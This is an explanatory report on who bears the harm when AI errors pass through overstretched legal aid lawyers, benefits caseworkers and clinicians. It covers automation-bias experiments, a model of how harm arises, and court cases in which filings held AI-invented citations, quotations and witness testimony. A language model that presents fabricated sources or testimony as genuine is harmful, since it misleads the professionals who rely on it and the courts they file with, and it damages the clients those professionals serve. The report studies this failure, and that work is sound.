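# Who bears the harm when AI errors pass through overstretched legal aid, health and benefits workers

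## How does an AI mistake reach someone through an overstretched professional?

Legal aid lawyers, benefits caseworkers, social workers and community health workers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, summarise interviews and look up rules. Many of these tools use large language models, programs that produce text by predicting likely next words. The people these workers help usually did not choose the tool and never see it. If the worker does not correct an error in its output, someone can lose a home or an income, or miss out on a fair appeal or the right treatment. Who bears the harm depends on the law and on how much time the worker had to check.

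Suppose a tenant facing eviction goes to a law centre, a charity that gives free legal help. The solicitor has twenty minutes for her and asks an AI tool to draft her defence. The draft says that the landlord should have served a particular notice, and it cites a court decision that does not exist. The solicitor thinks the draft is sensible, so he signs and files it. The landlord's lawyer may search for the decision, fail to find it and tell the judge, who starts to doubt the rest of the defence. Or nobody may check, and the judge may decide the case on other grounds, so the invented decision makes no difference. The tenant may be worst off if every citation is real but the draft leaves out her best argument. Nothing in the filing shows the omission, and she loses her home without anyone knowing there was a mistake.

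The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) concerned a similar filing. A barrister acting for a homeless client of Haringey Law Centre cited five nonexistent cases. She denied using AI, and the judges did not find that she had.

The solicitor in the example is an intermediary, a professional or lay worker who uses an AI tool and passes advice, a document or a decision on to someone else. The tenant is the affected person. The mistake is a passed error, an AI error that the intermediary does not correct before acting on it. The law centre is the deployer, the organisation that puts the tool into use. The vendor is the company that sold the tool, whether or not it developed the underlying language model.

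### Advising, recording and deciding

The effect of an error that an intermediary passes on depends on the intermediary's job. Some intermediaries advise people, such as lawyers and caseworkers. These lawyers include appointed counsel, whom a court assigns and the public pays when a person cannot afford a lawyer. Caseworkers, who often work for charities, help people apply for benefits but do not decide the claim. Other intermediaries write records that colleagues later rely on, such as a social worker's notes on a home visit. Others make decisions, above all eligibility workers, the government employees who grant or refuse benefits.

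Whether anyone else notices the mistake depends on where it appears. In court, an opponent has a strong reason to check a citation. People refused benefits normally get a letter, so they know about the decision and can challenge it. But if a caseworker wrongly tells someone that she does not qualify, she may never apply, and then there is no decision to appeal. A false sentence in a case record can go unread for years, until a new social worker reads it and assumes a colleague saw what it describes.

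One job can combine these roles. Community health workers visit households to give basic care and refer patients onwards. The South African workers in *A realist perspective on optimizing community health workers’ roles and functions* also helped people with grant applications, identity papers and housing, because government offices were hard to reach. A health worker in that position could pass on a benefits error as easily as a medical one.

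### Four kinds of error, and why they are hard to see

A fabrication, commonly called a hallucination, is content the AI invented, such as a nonexistent case or a statement nobody made. A misstatement gets a real source wrong, for instance by turning something an authority may do into something it must do. An outdated rule is one that used to be correct. This error could easily happen with SNAP, the federal food benefit. GBH's *With new federal rules, state is struggling to help people stay on* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the United States began phasing in a rule that recipients must work at least 20 hours a week unless they are exempt. A tool that relied on older text would present the old rule as current. An omission leaves out something the output should include, such as a danger sign in a sick child or a filing deadline.

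In *Ayinde* the judges warned that free chatbots give coherent, plausible answers that may be entirely wrong, and may quote passages that do not appear in the genuine sources they cite. They also cited guidance from the Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, that a model's data may be out of date. How often these errors occur varies with the model and the task, but they stay about as hard to spot, because a language model produces likely text and an invented citation has the same form as a real one. A supervisor can often tell where a trainee was unsure because the paragraph is muddled, whereas an AI draft tends to read equally smoothly where it is right and where it is wrong.

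The four kinds of error also differ in how hard they are to check. A worker can usually find out whether a case exists by searching a free public database. To catch a misstatement, she has to read the source. To catch an outdated rule, she has to know or suspect that the rule has changed. An omission leaves her nothing to look up, so she must already know what belongs there or redo the work. Publicly documented incidents therefore probably over-represent fabrications, which are easy to prove, and under-represent omissions.

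### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource intermediary is someone whose caseload, pay, training or equipment leaves little time or means to check an AI tool's output. The available figures measure different things in different fields, so ranking the fields by them would be a mistake.

The most extreme numbers come from public defence, the representation of accused people at public expense. *California Public Defense Workloads and Staffing* (Brink, Charles and colleagues, 2025) found one lawyer with 454 open misdemeanour (minor offence) cases, where national standards imply between 40 and 80. Another had received about 2,000 cases in ten months, which leaves less than an hour for each. These figures describe individual lawyers, not averages, but 86% of the chief public defenders surveyed disagreed that they had enough trial lawyers. Some Californian counties instead pay private lawyers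 a flat fee, so every extra hour on a case, including time spent checking, makes it less profitable. CalMatters reported that some of these lawyers carry more than three times the highest recommended caseload.

The best recent figure for civil legal aid, which covers matters such as housing and benefits, is the share of eligible applicants who are turned away. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, from the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), reports that the organisations LSC funds across the United States turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year. Of the people they help, 29% get full representation and the rest get advice or a brief service.

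Benefits workers in Massachusetts each handle roughly 1,300 SNAP cases, up from about 850 before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group. FRAC campaigns for more funding and describes the figure only as reported, but state data are consistent with a heavy workload. GBH reported that the state's benefits agency failed to answer more than half of its calls in March 2026.

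The Department for Education's *Children's social work workforce* gives an average of 15.2 cases per full-time-equivalent social worker in England in September 2025, the lowest since the series began in 2017. This average takes no account of how complex the cases are. In a poll by the trade publication Community Care, reported in *Most social workers’ caseloads far exceed DfE average, finds poll*, most respondents said their caseloads were far above the previous year's official average of 15.4. The poll may well have attracted the most burdened workers, so the true average could lie somewhere between the two.

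In community health, *The potential of a “next generation” of community health workers* gives the usual catchment area as about 1,000 people per worker. Whether that is too many depends on what the worker must do for them. One of the South African workers called 80 households, very likely fewer than 1,000 people, "undoable".

### Why scarcity brings the tools in and the checks down

These organisations want AI in large part because they are overstretched. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* describes American states adopting it to reduce benefits workers' caseloads before stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility reviews take effect, though advocates see little evidence of safeguards. According to FRAC, the federal law that tightened SNAP's rules also cuts the federal share of the programme's administrative costs from 50% to 25% and ties financial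 penalties for states to their payment error rates. In civil legal aid, LSC announced on 2 December 2026 that seven organisations would test Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, for a year. In England, BASW's *Safe workloads children's social workers urgently needed* reports that an official working group wants evidence on how AI could make social work more efficient, and research into whether the time saved is spent with families.

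The shortage that makes a drafting tool attractive also makes its drafts hard to check. If checking one draft properly takes twenty minutes, the Californian lawyer with under an hour per case would spend more than a third of the client's time on it. Delegating the check is also difficult, since none of the 33 public defender offices whose staffing Brink and colleagues verified met the recommended level of paralegals, investigators and other support staff. When the researchers asked lawyers how they coped, most used the word "triage".

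In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described agencies such as schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and legal services offices, whose workers deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Lipsky saw a contradiction in these jobs, because workers are supposed to respond to each person as an individual but in practice have to process people in bulk. As Chang and Brewer (2022) read him, their discretion comes more from coping with administrative dilemmas than from their own values. If that is right, accepting a plausible AI draft after a glance is another way of coping, and telling workers to be careful will achieve little unless the queue gets shorter. Experiments on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own correct judgement or contrary evidence) can test part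 of this. Workers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore AI suggestions that are correct.

Refusing to use AI tools also carries risks, because for many of the 1.8 million people whom legal aid organisations turn away, the alternative to AI-assisted help may be no help.

### A simple model of harm

The chain from error to harm can be written as a multiplication:

people harmed = cases × error rate × share not caught × share that changes the outcome × share not reversed in time

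Each share applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Invented share | Cases left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers handle cases with the tool | | 10,000 |
| The output contains an error | 5% | 500 |
| The worker does not catch it (60% caught) | 40% | 200 |
| The error changes the outcome | 30% | 60 |
| Nobody reverses the outcome in time (25% reversed) | 75% | 45 |

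So 45 people out of 10,000 are harmed, although the tool was wrong in 500 cases. Suppose the vendor then halves the error rate to 2.5%, and workers check less carefully because the tool seems more reliable, catching only 20% of its errors. The tool makes 250 errors, workers miss 200 of them, and 45 people are again harmed. A more accurate tool reduces harm only if workers' checking doesn't decline enough to cancel the improvement.

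Here, "in time" means before the person suffers the loss. GBH reported that Merideth Lively, a SNAP recipient in Massachusetts, lost food benefits after a supervisor missed or got wrong some details in a renewal interview. The agency reversed the decision, but only after two months of calls and office visits, so Lively counts as harmed by the months without benefits.

That was a human error that did not involve AI, and it points to a limit of the model. The 45 are people harmed by passed errors, and the figure does not show whether they would have fared better without the tool. Finding that out would require the same calculation for unaided work, plus some allowance for people who got help only because the tool saved time. The model also gives an average. If a tool has one benefits rule wrong, it may be wrong for every claimant the rule applies to, so an office could go a year with no harm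 and then harm hundreds of people in a month.

### Who can carry the loss

Four parties can bear the loss. The affected person usually bears it first. The worker may lose a job, a licence or money. For example, a court may impose a penalty on a lawyer, called a sanction, which usually does not go to the client. The deployer, or the public body that funds it, may have to pay compensation or redo the work. The vendor or developer may owe damages or lose customers. A remedy is whatever the affected person can obtain, such as a reversed decision, a corrected record, a new hearing or money. Without a remedy, she still bears the loss, however severely a court or regulator punishes anyone else.

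Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system fails, the blame may fall on a person who had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. She did not think this always happens. When software in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer.

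The idea fits some intermediaries better than others. A lawyer can look up a case for free, so she has far more control than those pilots had, and it seems fair to blame her if she doesn't. An eligibility worker with 1,300 cases and a tool her agency chose is much closer to what Elish had in mind. Elish also said explicitly that she was writing about perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The worker can be blamed while the client bears the loss, and penalizing the worker may not compensate the client. In *Ayinde*, the barrister and the law centre each had to pay £2,000 to the council their client had been suing.

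## Do busy professionals catch the AI's mistakes?

Whether a worker deserves blame for letting an AI error through depends partly on whether someone in her position could have caught it. In experiments, trained caseworkers and doctors missed many wrong suggestions, including on questions they could probably have answered correctly alone. In most of these experiments, the tools also raised average accuracy, and in some, workers ignored a lot of good advice.

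### An experiment with benefits caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who had about four years' experience on average. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers used federal quality-control data to identify mistakes that government agencies often make and based the questions on them. At least two experts confirmed every answer. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income, which she can do only if she is over 60 or disabled.

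The researchers randomly assigned 31 of the caseworkers to answer alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared these suggestions in advance instead of using a live chatbot. They collected right and wrong answers from language models, kept the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one for each question, and chose which to display. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%, so the results also offer some evidence about models better than those available in 2025.

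The caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, where guessing would have given 20% to 25%. Those who saw a chatbot's suggestions got 70.4% right on average. That average depends heavily on the mix of chatbots, because 51 of these 94 caseworkers saw suggestions from one that was at least 96% accurate. Those 51 scored 76.3%. Caseworkers whose chatbot was 80% to 93% accurate scored 73.2%, and those whose chatbot was 53% to 73% accurate scored 57.1%, still better than working alone.

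### The effect of a wrong suggestion

Gosciak and colleagues isolated the effect of a single suggestion by looking at the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. These questions were harder than the rest, and the unaided group got only 38% of them right. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 72.9%, and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5%. The drop was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% without a suggestion to 29.7% with a wrong one. Most of the caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion on an easy question could probably have answered correctly without it.

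The model in the previous section assumed that workers catch 60% of the tool's errors. In this experiment, caseworkers overcame about 19% of wrong suggestions overall and 30% on easy questions. Some of the failures weren't due to automation bias, since a caseworker who doesn't know a rule can't correct a chatbot that has it wrong. But the fall from 75% to 30% is harder to explain without automation bias.

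Four of the 45 questions had answers that depended on the client's own circumstances, such as her age or whether she was self-employed. Unaided caseworkers got 33.1% of these right, while those who saw a wrong suggestion got 6.9% right. Four questions is a very small sample, but clients most need a person to look at their case when the question is of this kind.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On average, they thought about 76% of the suggestions were correct. They also followed the suggestions about equally often whatever the chatbot's quality, so the experiment doesn't support the worry that workers will check less as tools improve. But at the caseworkers' typical pace the whole test took about half an hour,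 and habits of trust may take months to form.

Caseworkers took about as long with the suggestions as without them, a median of 37 seconds per question compared with 38. Reading a suggestion takes a few seconds, so the aided group probably spent less time working out the answer themselves, although the researchers did not measure this.

Halfway through, an attention check told participants to choose an answer they would normally reject, and 37% failed it. Gosciak and colleagues kept these participants in their main results because real caseworkers are distracted too, which seems a reasonable choice. Among the 79 who passed, accuracy on the easy questions still fell from 78.7% to 23.9% after a wrong suggestion. This drop was larger than in the full group, which suggests that telling staff to concentrate would not have solved the problem.

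### How accurate a tool has to be

These figures make it possible to estimate how accurate a tool must be before it helps on average. Call the tool's accuracy *p*. A correct suggestion raises the worker's accuracy by some amount (the gain) and a wrong one lowers it (the loss). The tool helps on average if

*p* × gain > (1 − *p*) × loss,

which rearranges to

*p* > loss ÷ (gain + loss).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the results of Gosciak and colleagues.

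| Questions | Right unaided | Right with correct suggestion | Right with wrong suggestion | Gain (points) | Loss (points) | Break-even accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 10.4 | 45.3 | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 25.2 | 31.7 | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 45.3 | 9.2 | 17% |

On hard questions, even a tool that is right only one time in five would slightly improve caseworkers' accuracy, because their accuracy without it was so low. On easy questions, the tool has to be right more than four times in five to help.

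The researchers also tested a chatbot that Los Angeles caseworkers had been piloting. It got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, which is above all three thresholds, but only 76% when the researchers rewrote the questions without answer options. If it were 76% accurate at every difficulty level, it would help with medium and hard questions but do harm on easy ones. Its accuracy is probably higher on easy questions, though, since the language models gave fewer wrong answers to those.

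I would not lean heavily on the exact figure of 81%, which rests on four questions and is probably too high.

The researchers sorted the questions by how well the unaided group did on them, so a question could count as easy partly because a few caseworkers guessed well. If so, the true unaided accuracy on easy questions is below 75%. If it were 70%, the break-even point would fall to 72%. Hard questions have the opposite bias, so their break-even point is probably above 17%. The exact break-even points are less certain than the general pattern that the better workers do without the tool, the better the tool has to be.

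The experiment also simplified the job. Caseworkers chose answers from a list and saw suggestions without writing a prompt. The researchers did not follow any clients, so we can't tell from the results how many wrong answers would have lost someone food benefits. The break-even calculation also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but wrongly telling a client that she qualifies is easier to put right than wrongly telling her that she doesn't, because a client who thinks she qualifies will apply, and the eligibility worker may correct the mistake.

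### Gains and losses fall on different people

Suppose 100 clients bring easy questions to an office whose tool is right 85% of the time. Without the tool, 75 of them would get correct advice. With it, 77 would, but some clients would be worse off. Among the 85 whose caseworker sees a correct suggestion, about nine more would get correct advice than without the tool. Among the 15 whose caseworker sees a wrong suggestion, about seven would get wrong advice when they would otherwise have got correct advice. With hard questions, about 39 clients gain for every one who loses.

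Gosciak and colleagues compared groups, so they could not observe any one person switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) observed such switches in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by asking 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions alone and then reconsider after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy over 736 answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Only one doctor did worse overall, but some of the other doctors' patients would still have been worse off.

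These doctors resisted wrong advice much better than the caseworkers did. When they started with the right answer and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. They were working in their own specialty and had committed to an answer before seeing the model's, and either could explain the difference. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may also have come from taking a second look at the question. Citations did not reliably protect the doctors from the model's errors. When they thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases.

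An organisation that measures only average accuracy would miss the 23 correct answers that doctors abandoned. Adopting the tool may still be right, because the 110 corrections are valuable, but they do not help a patient whose doctor abandoned the right answer.

### Doctors with flawed diagnoses and drafts

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects people from AI errors. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the patients.

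The first group scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice as large. Using the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of doctors in both groups chose to use it.

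The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice was worse than none. Its error rate of one in two is also far higher than a clinic should expect from a current model. But it does show that wrong advice did considerable damage despite 20 hours of training, which is more than most overstretched organisations could give their staff.

Many intermediaries use AI to write drafts that they then approve, which is a different task from diagnosis. Biro and colleagues studied this task in 2025 in a simulation described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors, according to a summary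 by Epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload.

Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on AI tools that turn speech into clinical notes, reports that checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who was in the room can check a note against her own memory of the conversation, which is probably easier than checking advice about an unfamiliar rule. But in one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that rate, a worker with 20 notes a day would need an hour and a half. The review also found that omissions may be particularly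 hard to spot.

### Time pressure and workload

Six cases in 75 minutes would be a generous allowance for a public defender or a benefits office. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested time pressure directly, though with an image-analysis tool instead of a language model. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for each of half the images.

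The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a type of genetic test. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI's. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the countdown made the errors larger, increasing their average distance from the true figure from 19 to 28 percentage points. Average reliance on the AI also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

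Time pressure seems to have made the experts rely somewhat more on the AI without producing more reversals. But with only 19 reversals in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. The 7% may also be too high, because some experts would have changed their estimates after two weeks even without AI. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with AI, yet harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29. Whether the tool was an improvement therefore depends on which matters more, the size of the average error or getting the right side of a threshold. For a benefits claimant near an income limit, the threshold matters more.

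Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown may not reproduce the pressure in a real laboratory, which comes from the number of cases. They also note that earlier research was mixed on whether people rely on automation more or less when short of time. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which is a concern for organisations that depend on junior or lay staff. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, however, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy.

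A heavy workload can also make people ignore a tool. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a field study of radiologists in three hospital departments. In two departments, the radiologists found it so tiring to reconcile the AI's findings with their own that they stopped taking the AI into account. Similarly, clinicians who receive too many automated alerts start dismissing them.

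These results fit together if overloaded people tend to do whatever takes least effort. It is easiest to send a draft that a tool has finished, and to ignore a tool's opinion on work the professional has to do anyway. None of these experiments tested this conjecture. If it is right, heavy caseloads should lead professionals to let more errors through where AI writes court documents, letters or case notes, and to ignore more useful advice where AI offers a second opinion.

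### Is ignoring good advice the larger problem?

Gosciak and colleagues think under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct suggestions, matters more than automation bias, and they argue that it becomes "the much larger problem" as chatbots improve. Once their chatbots were more than about 80% accurate, the caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind, and above 90% it levelled off. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right.

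The strongest medical evidence for this view comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 101 generalist doctors in the United States to write management plans for patients whose cases would normally go to a specialist. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The researchers varied the order. Specialists had already rated how much good or harm each of thousands of possible actions would do.

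Doctors wrote better plans with access to AI, but they left out many appropriate actions it had recommended and scored below leading models working alone. In the cases where they used the AI, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have beaten both their actual scores and the AI's. The doctors knew useful things that the AI had missed, so replacing them with it would have lost that knowledge.

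The scoring may exaggerate the doctors' omissions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when a plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without writing them down. Still, this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The caseworker experiment allows a rough test of which problem is larger. If a chatbot were right 85% of the time on 100 questions like the 35 that Gosciak and colleagues analysed, caseworkers would give about 23 wrong answers despite seeing a correct suggestion. Wrong suggestions would lead caseworkers to get about three questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The second number would exceed the first only if the chatbot's accuracy fell below about 42%. Even on easy questions, where wrong suggestions do most damage, the numbers are about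 12 and seven. By this measure, Gosciak and colleagues are right by a wide margin.

Most of the 23 clients would have received wrong advice without the tool too, so it failed to help them but did not make them worse off. The other three lost correct advice because the office used the tool. The 23 should be the main worry if all that matters is how many people get the right answer, but the three may matter more to the question of who has a complaint against the office or the vendor.

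It also isn't obvious how to help the 23 without hurting more people like the three. The caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, so encouraging them to trust the chatbot would presumably make them accept more of both. If they copied every suggestion, they would get 85 of the 100 questions right instead of about 65, but the number of clients who lost correct advice because of the tool would double, from about three to about six. Many offices would accept that exchange, and they would have a good case if the tool really was 85% accurate.

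An office rarely knows how accurate its AI tool is on its own clients' questions. A rule change, such as the one to SNAP's work requirement, can make the tool wrong on one subject while barely changing its overall accuracy. Caseworkers who had learned to copy the tool's answers would be less likely to notice the errors.

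## What has happened to clients of legal aid and appointed lawyers?

No real client had anything at stake in those experiments. The best evidence about real clients comes from published court decisions, which describe the lawyers in much more detail than their clients. Most of the clients whose outcome is known lost months, and several also got a new lawyer and a second chance. No court in the cases below has found that a client lost for good because of an AI error, although some of the cases are unfinished.

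### An appointed lawyer with a specialist tool

John Farris pleaded guilty to federal charges in Kentucky. The sentencing judge found that he had played a leading role in drug trafficking and raised his score under the federal sentencing guidelines by two levels. In the middle of the guidelines table, two levels raise the recommended sentence for someone with little or no criminal record from 57–71 months to 70–87 months. Farris appealed against the increase. His appointed lawyer was Steven Howe.

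According to *United States v. Farris* (2026), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Howe had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, to produce a first draft of the appeal brief. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and repeated the process for the reply brief. The main brief contained three quotations that the judges could not find in any legal source. It attributed one to the official commentary on the guidelines and two to real Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*.

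The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It claimed that the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld one. The court in *Anthony* did overturn an increase, but because of a counting method that had nothing to do with Farris, and the defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor.

The judges noticed the problem themselves, and their first clue was the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they ordered Howe to explain, he admitted that he had used AI and had not checked the draft properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline, but did not fine him.

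Farris got a new appointed lawyer, and the court restarted the briefing without ruling on his sentence, so in April 2026 his appeal was back where it had been before Howe filed anything. The delay does lasting harm mainly if Farris wins his challenge to the sentence too late to benefit fully.

Lack of time does not seem to explain this error. Six hours should have been enough to look up three quotations, and the judges did not mention a heavy caseload in their opinion. Howe, who had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, said he was unfamiliar with the program. He may also have trusted it because of who sold it. The judges warned that lawyers need to know how a tool can go wrong even when it comes from a trusted legal publisher. Searching for the two cases by name would not have revealed the error, because both exist.

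### A homeless man who already had somewhere to live

Frederick Ayinde, the client in the Haringey case, was much worse off. *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (Ritchie, 2025), the first ruling on the false citations, gives his history. Ayinde had chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, and he lost his home in May 2023. His doctors told the council that homelessness endangered his life, but the council decided that he was not a priority. He slept on park benches, and in July 2024 he had a heart attack. A county court quashed the council's decision that August. The council still did not house him, so Haringey Law Centre went to the High Court on his behalf, and legal aid paid for both the solicitor and the barrister.

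The barrister cited the five nonexistent cases in the written grounds, and also misstated the law by claiming that the council had to house Ayinde while it reviewed his case. The statute only allows this. In October 2024 a deputy judge ordered the council to house him, and it did. It was February 2025 before a lawyer at the council who was new to the case looked for the five decisions and could not find them. By then Ayinde had been housed for months, and the parties later settled his main claim.

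The false citations therefore did not lose Ayinde his housing. They may even have helped him, because the deputy judge presumably read the grounds before anyone questioned the citations. But his claim was strong without them. Ritchie thought the medical evidence was strong and asked why anyone would "put a fake case in". The council had also ignored so many court orders that Ritchie barred it from defending the claim. A client with a weaker claim and a more diligent opponent could have fared much worse.

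AI use was suspected in this case but not admitted. The barrister first said that she had copied a citation from her own list of cases. She later said that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Ritchie made no finding about AI. The High Court of Justice later considered her conduct and saw two possibilities: she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court. The judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision, but they referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

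The penalty also fell on people other than the barrister. The law centre had to pay the council £2,000, and Ritchie took another £2,000 off the barrister's fees that Ayinde's side could recover. The law centre has minimal public funding and a very large caseload, so some of the loss probably fell on other people who needed its help. The High Court judges accepted that it was overstretched but pointed out that legal aid had paid for this case. The centre had never checked barristers' citations before, but now does.

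The same barrister also drafted documents for a second Haringey Law Centre client. In April 2025 a substitute barrister told a county court judge that those documents cited cases that did not exist. The High Court judgment covers what the county court judge did about the barrister who drafted them, but not what happened to the client.

### Four more criminal defendants

In *People v. Alvarez*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in October 2025, the attorney LeRoy George Siddell opposed a motion to dismiss that could have ended Raziel Ruiz Alvarez's appeal. He cited one decision that does not exist and two that were irrelevant, and he quoted words that do not appear in a fourth. When the court challenged him, Siddell admitted that he had not verified cases supplied by AI and said that he had felt rushed. He had taken courses on AI and knew that it could invent cases, but his training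 did not prevent the error, as was also true of the doctors in the Pakistani trial.

Siddell had to pay the court $1,500. He withdrew, and the court had a new lawyer appointed for Alvarez and restarted the briefing. The court did not say in its order whether Siddell was publicly or privately paid.

Malikhi Coleman was in prison in Ohio for murder when his lawyer, William Norman, asked an appeals court to reopen his appeal. The application alleged that the prosecutor had made inflammatory remarks to the jury and that Coleman's previous lawyer should have complained about them. Lucci (2026) explains in *State v. Coleman* that the prosecutor never made those remarks. Norman's paralegal had uploaded case materials to ChatGPT, which invented the remarks, and Norman had sworn that the application was true. Three members of the prosecutor's staff searched for the quotations. The application had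 cited the court reporter's signature page as the source of one quotation.

Norman admitted using AI, but his conduct afterwards made things worse for his client. He did not withdraw the false quotations when the prosecution exposed them. After the court refused the application in June 2025, he took the case to the Ohio Supreme Court without mentioning the fabrications. He showed the appeals court a new AI policy for his firm, which still contained the placeholder "[Insert Date]". Two months after the hearing on his conduct, he filed a motion for another client in which one section ended with ChatGPT's offer to draft the next.

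In March 2026 the court set a penalty of $2,000, which Norman had already paid to the prosecutor's office in a settlement. It referred him for discipline, removed him from the case and gave Coleman 90 days to file a new application. The new deadline helped Coleman because Ohio normally allows 90 days from the appeal judgment, and Norman had filed on the final day. Without it, Coleman would have needed the court to excuse a very late application, though he still lost ten months. The court also told Norman to write four letters of apology, to the prosecutor, the trial judge and two of Coleman's earlier lawyers. Coleman was to receive a plain-language explanation and the telephone numbers of two public defender offices.

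Oscar Sandoval is serving a life sentence in New Mexico for the murder of his children's mother. Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in private practice in Santa Fe, handled his appeal. According to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* (2026), a Reuters report, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". His brief described police testimony nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said he had shown a lack of concern for his client. Aarons admitted using ChatGPT and called it an honest mistake. A public defender took over the appeal, which was still pending.

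Coleman's and Sandoval's lawyers both filed invented facts, which are harder to check than invented law. To check what a witness or prosecutor said at trial, a lawyer has to search the transcript, which in Coleman's case ran to more than 650 pages. If an automatic transcript is unreliable, the lawyer may have to go back to the recording.

The fourth defendant, Hayes, was represented by a federal public defender who cited a nonexistent decision in *United States v. Hayes*. The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors* (2026) reports that a federal judge fined the lawyer $1,500 and that he refused to admit to anything more than a minor error. The California Appellate Law Podcast adds that notice of the sanction went to every judge in the district and to every state bar where he held a licence. Neither source mentions what happened to Hayes.

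### Winning despite false citations

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) shows that even a badly flawed brief need not ruin a client's case. A private immigration firm in California represented three asylum seekers who were challenging a decision by the immigration authorities. Unlicensed law graduates wrote the firm's briefs, and its attorneys did not normally check the citations. The opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and attributed invented or misplaced quotations to two real ones. The government's lawyers did not point out these errors.

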